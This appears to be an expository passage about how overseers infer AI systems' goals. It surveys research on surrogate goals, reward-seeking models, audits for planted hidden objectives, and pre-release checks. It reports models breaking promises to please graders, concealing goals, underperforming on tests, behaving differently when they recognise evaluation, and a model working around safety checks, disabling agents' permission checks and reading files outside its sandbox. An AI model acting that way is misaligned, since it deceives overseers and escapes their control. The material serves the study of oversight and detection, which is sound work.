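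Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared these methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements substantially more often than changes to delegates' utility functions, and the average gains were larger. However, changing utility functions tended to make it easier for the players to agree on which improvement to use.

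### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the model's user, for example by offering a choice between leaving a market and facing $100 worth of hostile advertising. In a second version of each scenario, the person threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in equally often in both versions.

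Simply explaining surrogate goals in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples, worked much better. So did a three-step method in which the model checks for a threat to burn money, translates it into an ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The models tested were several generations old, and one of them, GPT-3.5, often refused to do the translation.

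Oesterheld and colleagues also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. It had the fewest side effects overall, because the models respond normally when they find no threat to burn money.

In the three-step method, the model that makes the final decision never acquires the surrogate goal, a concern about burning money. It responds to what looks like an ordinary threat, and the surrounding software makes the whole system act as if it had that goal. A threatener who inspected only the model would not find the goal, and would also need to see the software to know that threatening to burn money would work.

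## Overseers who inspect an AI system's goals

The factory owner in Lyon read a program's goal before deciding whether to let it run. Developers of AI systems make a similar decision, but they have no tool that simply displays the goal, so they and outside evaluators look for signs of it. What they find affects whether the developers train the system further, release it or give it more computing power, so a system that appears to have the wrong goal may never get to use its skills.

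Developers can test an AI system in only a tiny fraction of the situations it will meet, so they mostly treat its goals as evidence of how it will behave in the rest. Employers ask applicants why they want a job for a similar reason.

### What overseers can examine

GoalBot, the program that cooperated only with opponents it could prove wanted human welfare, needed code that spelled out how the opponent chose its moves. A language model has no such code. It is a neural network, a fairly short program that does arithmetic with billions of numbers called weights. Nobody writes the weights; training adjusts them gradually to improve the model's outputs. A developer can display every weight, but none is labeled as a goal, and no line of the program states one either. Language models can often read a small program's code and predict how it will play the prisoner's dilemma, but nobody can predict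 a large network's behavior by reading its weights.

An AI system may also have no single goal for overseers to find. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation, but think about how it will be scored when a task resembles its training. They therefore describe what a model pursues only in a particular kind of situation.

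Overseers examine three things instead of reading the weights directly: the system's behaviour, the reasoning it writes down, and its internal activations.

Behaviour is the easiest thing to observe, but systems with different goals can behave in the same way. Højmark and colleagues are interested in "reward-seekers", models that work out what their grader will reward and then do it. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A reward-seeker is much like the hireling in the payment test. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, it behaves exactly like a model that cares about their intentions. Here the overseers would prefer the enthusiast, a system that values the intended result, and they worry about what a reward-seeker will do when no grader is rewarding it. The mirror-image inspector seemed far-fetched when the goal was paperclips, but it is fairly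 realistic when developers like the goal.

To distinguish reward-seeking models from models that care about their developers' wishes, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The second set reverses these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that cares about its developers' wishes should keep the promise more often after training on the first set, and a reward-seeker should keep it more often after training on the second.

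They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. In a late version, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy. In an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. These versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum writer vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, but did not find the effect.

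Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read that too. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but acted to please it in 39 to 42 percent. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have missed some of these cases.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes while it processes a particular input. Researchers have had some success in connecting patterns of activation with ideas that people can recognise. According to the AI company Anthropic, such analyses indicate that its model Mythos 5 was aware that its actions were transgressive when it acted recklessly in service of a user's goal. Anthropic also reports that the activations of another model, Sonnet 5, appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. These findings concern what a model recognises,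 so an overseer still has to infer its goals. A system can recognise that an action breaks a rule without having the goal of breaking rules.

### Looking for goals that researchers have planted

To measure how well these methods work, researchers need systems whose goals they already know. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

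Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that such games need human auditors, who can't play again once they know the answer. They also report a less encouraging result from a game by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access (sending a model inputs and reading its outputs) wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, flattery, or a wish for users to become emotionally attached. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on examples of it or on documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden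 behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual conversation format. Averaged over all the tools, success was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them. How well an overseer can read a model's goal therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on what the goal is.

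Tools that read activations sometimes helped a lot. By conversation alone, the investigator identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only one of 16 runs, compared with eight when it used a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features and 14 when it used another that describes them in ordinary language. But these tools helped little overall, and they made results slightly worse on average for the models trained more strongly against confessing. One problem was that the investigator often failed to follow up good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, yet the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

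AuditBench doesn't measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model, because every target had something to find. False alarms may be a problem, since even a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

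These rates may be too high or too low for real systems. The researchers planted each behaviour with a narrow round of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger investigator would probably do better. Several of the planted behaviours, such as growing peppier as a conversation goes on, are also more like habits than goals.

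### Checks before release

A developer assessing a new model doesn't know the right answer in advance, so its assessment can't have a success rate like AuditBench's. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) combined evidence from fixed tests, automated conversations, activations, training data, monitoring of the model's use by Anthropic staff, and reports from outside testers.

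The monitoring found that in fewer than 0.01 percent of responses, the model worked around a safety check or started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that the model did this to finish users' tasks, not to pursue a goal of its own. The motive matters because it affects how the model would behave in other situations. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

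But outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal tests, had caught several recent incidents, including one in which the model read files outside the closed environment it was meant to work in. Anthropic acknowledged that its automated audit had thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several AI agents. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

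A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. The forum writer cheema (2026) discusses the assessment of the next model, Mythos 5.2, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's activations linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. As cheema points out, these figures do not show how the choices changed. A model that becomes slightly more careful during tests is less worrying than one that hides a goal, but either would make the audit less informative about ordinary use.

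### What an imperfect audit does to equally skilled systems

Suppose an audit catches 80 percent of systems with a goal the developers dislike, and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the others. All the systems are equally skilled, and 10 percent of them have the disliked goal. For every 1,000 systems, the results are:

| | Before the audit | Rejected | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disliked goal** | 100 | 80 | 20 |
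| **Other goals** | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

A system with the disliked goal has a 20 percent chance of being deployed, and any other system has a 95 percent chance. If 100 of 1,000 systems have the disliked goal before the audit, then on average 875 systems are deployed and 20 of them have that goal. The share with the disliked goal falls from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent.

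If a system can achieve its goal only after deployment, the audit makes its competence depend on what that goal is, though it doesn't make any system worse at planning. If the owner in Lyon used this audit and each program that passed made 10 million paperclips, an enthusiast would average 2 million and a hireling 9.5 million. The enthusiast would still fail the payment test, by a wider margin than with the owner's cheap tool.

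The audit also rejects some harmless systems. Of the 125 systems it rejects, 45 (36 percent) don't have the disliked goal. If only 1 percent of all systems had the goal, about 86 percent of the rejections would be mistakes. To avoid discarding harmless systems, a developer can investigate the rejected ones further.

These figures assume that skill doesn't affect detection, but more skilled systems may be harder to read. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The next table shows the effect of worse detection when the audit still wrongly rejects 5 percent of other systems. The middle rows use detection rates close to those for AuditBench's best tool and its hardest group of models.

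| Share of disliked systems caught | Their chance of deployment | Chance for other systems | Share of deployed systems with the disliked goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 95% | 2.3% |
| 58% | 42% | 95% | 4.7% |
| 22% | 78% | 95% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 10.0% |

In the last row, the audit rejects both kinds of system equally often, so its results no longer give information about their goals. If detection becomes steadily less likely as skill increases, goals strongly affect the success of moderately skilled systems but barely affect that of the most skilled.

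An audit like this can also create a correlation between goals and skill. Suppose half the systems are highly skilled, whatever their goals, and the audit catches 80 percent of the ordinary systems with the disliked goal but only 20 percent of the highly skilled ones. Of 100 systems with that goal, it lets through 10 ordinary systems and 40 highly skilled ones. Among deployed systems with the disliked goal, 80 percent are highly skilled, compared with 50 percent of the rest. Someone who studied only deployed systems might wrongly conclude that high skill leads to that goal, because the audit removed most of the ordinary systems that had it.

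Detection doesn't have to get worse, though, because overseers can use more capable AI systems too. They can also combine audits. If every system had to pass two audits that had the error rates in the first example and made their mistakes independently, only about 0.5 percent of the deployed systems would have the disliked goal. Real audits will share some blind spots, but not necessarily all. In AuditBench, an investigator using ordinary conversation found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17. When the investigator could also read transcripts from an automated auditing program, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41.

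### Training responds to behaviour

Auditors try to determine a system's goals and then accept or reject the system, whereas training changes the system based on its behavior. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If two models would give the same answers with the same probabilities, the grader has no basis for treating them differently, even if their goals differ.

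*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes deployment similarly. A customer gives the next job to the copy of a model that completed the last one, and a platform cuts off a copy that breaks a rule, so each copy's own actions determine what happens to it. This selection can also ignore things that people care about. An automated scorer that checks only whether a model finished its task rewards finishing even when a person would have wanted the model to stop.

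Training can still change a model's goals, because goals affect behaviour. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how it changes traits that nobody is trying to reward. For a trait that is visible in an answer, let s be 1 if the answer shows it and 0 if not. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the share of answers with the trait is then

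ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance on the right is positive if answers with the trait gain probability on average, and negative if they lose it. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The equation needs a second term if the update can change an answer's score for the trait, as can happen when researchers measure the trait from activations.

For example, suppose a training step raises the probability of every correct answer by a fifth and lowers that of every wrong answer by a fifth:

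| Kind of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 36% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong and plain | 40% | 32% |

The grader looks only at correctness, but the share of flattering answers still rises from 40 to 44 percent because the model's correct answers happen to be flattering more often than its wrong ones.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question usually came with a user's suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the training run. The grader rewarded only correct answers. After each update, they used the equation to estimate the change in how often the model followed wrong suggestions, and these estimates closely matched direct measurements. The equation is true by algebra,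 so the experiment mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms accurately from samples. They can't use the equation to predict which traits will go with high scores.

Reward-seeking might spread during training because working out what the grader will reward can help in almost every kind of task, while a habit that earns points in one kind may be useless in another. *Physics of RL* explores this in a simple mathematical model, where reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it is rare at first, as long as the tasks are diverse enough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a system might instead want to be deployed, whether or not it gets a high reward. Such a system would have a reason to pass an audit no matter what the audit tested for.

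Developers can also reward bad behaviour by accident. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises had rewarded guessing login credentials, and that related cheating had spread to exercises outside the training set. Anthropic checked every exercise in that part of the training and removed the faulty ones from future runs.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework meant to make this kind of diagnosis more systematic. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Developers could then try to remove the pressure that produces a bad trait, instead of relying on an audit to catch it later. In the screening example, if better training cut the share of systems with the disliked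 goal from 10 to 5 percent, 1.1 percent of deployed systems would have that goal after the same audit.

### Benefits and costs of readable goals

A system that others can read may find it easier to make promises they believe. The two copies of the late o3 version could make the same promise, but one would break it 9 percent of the time and the other 87 percent. Suppose a supervisor gains 10 from relying on a promise that the model keeps and loses 20 from relying on one that it breaks. Relying on the first copy is worth

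0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 20 = 7.3

on average, while relying on the second is worth −16.1. A supervisor who can't tell them apart, and thinks each equally likely, expects to lose 4.4 and should trust neither. If the supervisor can tell them apart, the more reliable copy gets the job and both sides can benefit. The other copy gains nothing from being readable, and a supervisor who had trusted both would now reject it.

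Being readable can also make a system easier to exploit. Suppose an AI agent is buying a bottling machine for Tanya and is willing to pay up to $50,000, while the seller would accept $30,000. If the seller can read the agent's limit and make a final offer, the price will be close to $50,000. Someone making threats could similarly read what a system most wants to protect. A surrogate goal, such as avoiding platinum spheres 42.82 centimetres across, might deflect some threats, but an auditor who found such an intense dislike in a system would probably be alarmed unless someone had explained why it was there.

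Much of this conflict disappears if developers can read a system's goals and its trading partners can't. But its partners then have to rely on what the developers tell them, unless an inspector they trust can confirm, without revealing anything else, that the system will keep a particular promise.

Even when inspection is private, overseers may end up rewarding the appearance of good goals. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may score well on alignment tests because it is good at predicting what graders want. Training against its bad behaviour might then teach it what graders reward in those situations without changing its goals. If developers used audit results as a training reward, they would select directly for systems that pass audits. Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping its assessments separate from training. Except where clearly marked, none of the tests use the same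 tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as the training.

A developer can weaken an audit by repeating it, even without training on the results. Suppose the developer makes a small adjustment to each rejected system that doesn't affect its goals, then audits it once more. If the two audits' errors are independent, a system with the disliked goal now has a 36 percent chance of deployment instead of 20 percent, and 3.9 percent of deployed systems have the goal instead of 2.3 percent. If the developer continued until every system had passed, the share would return to its pre-audit level of 10 percent.
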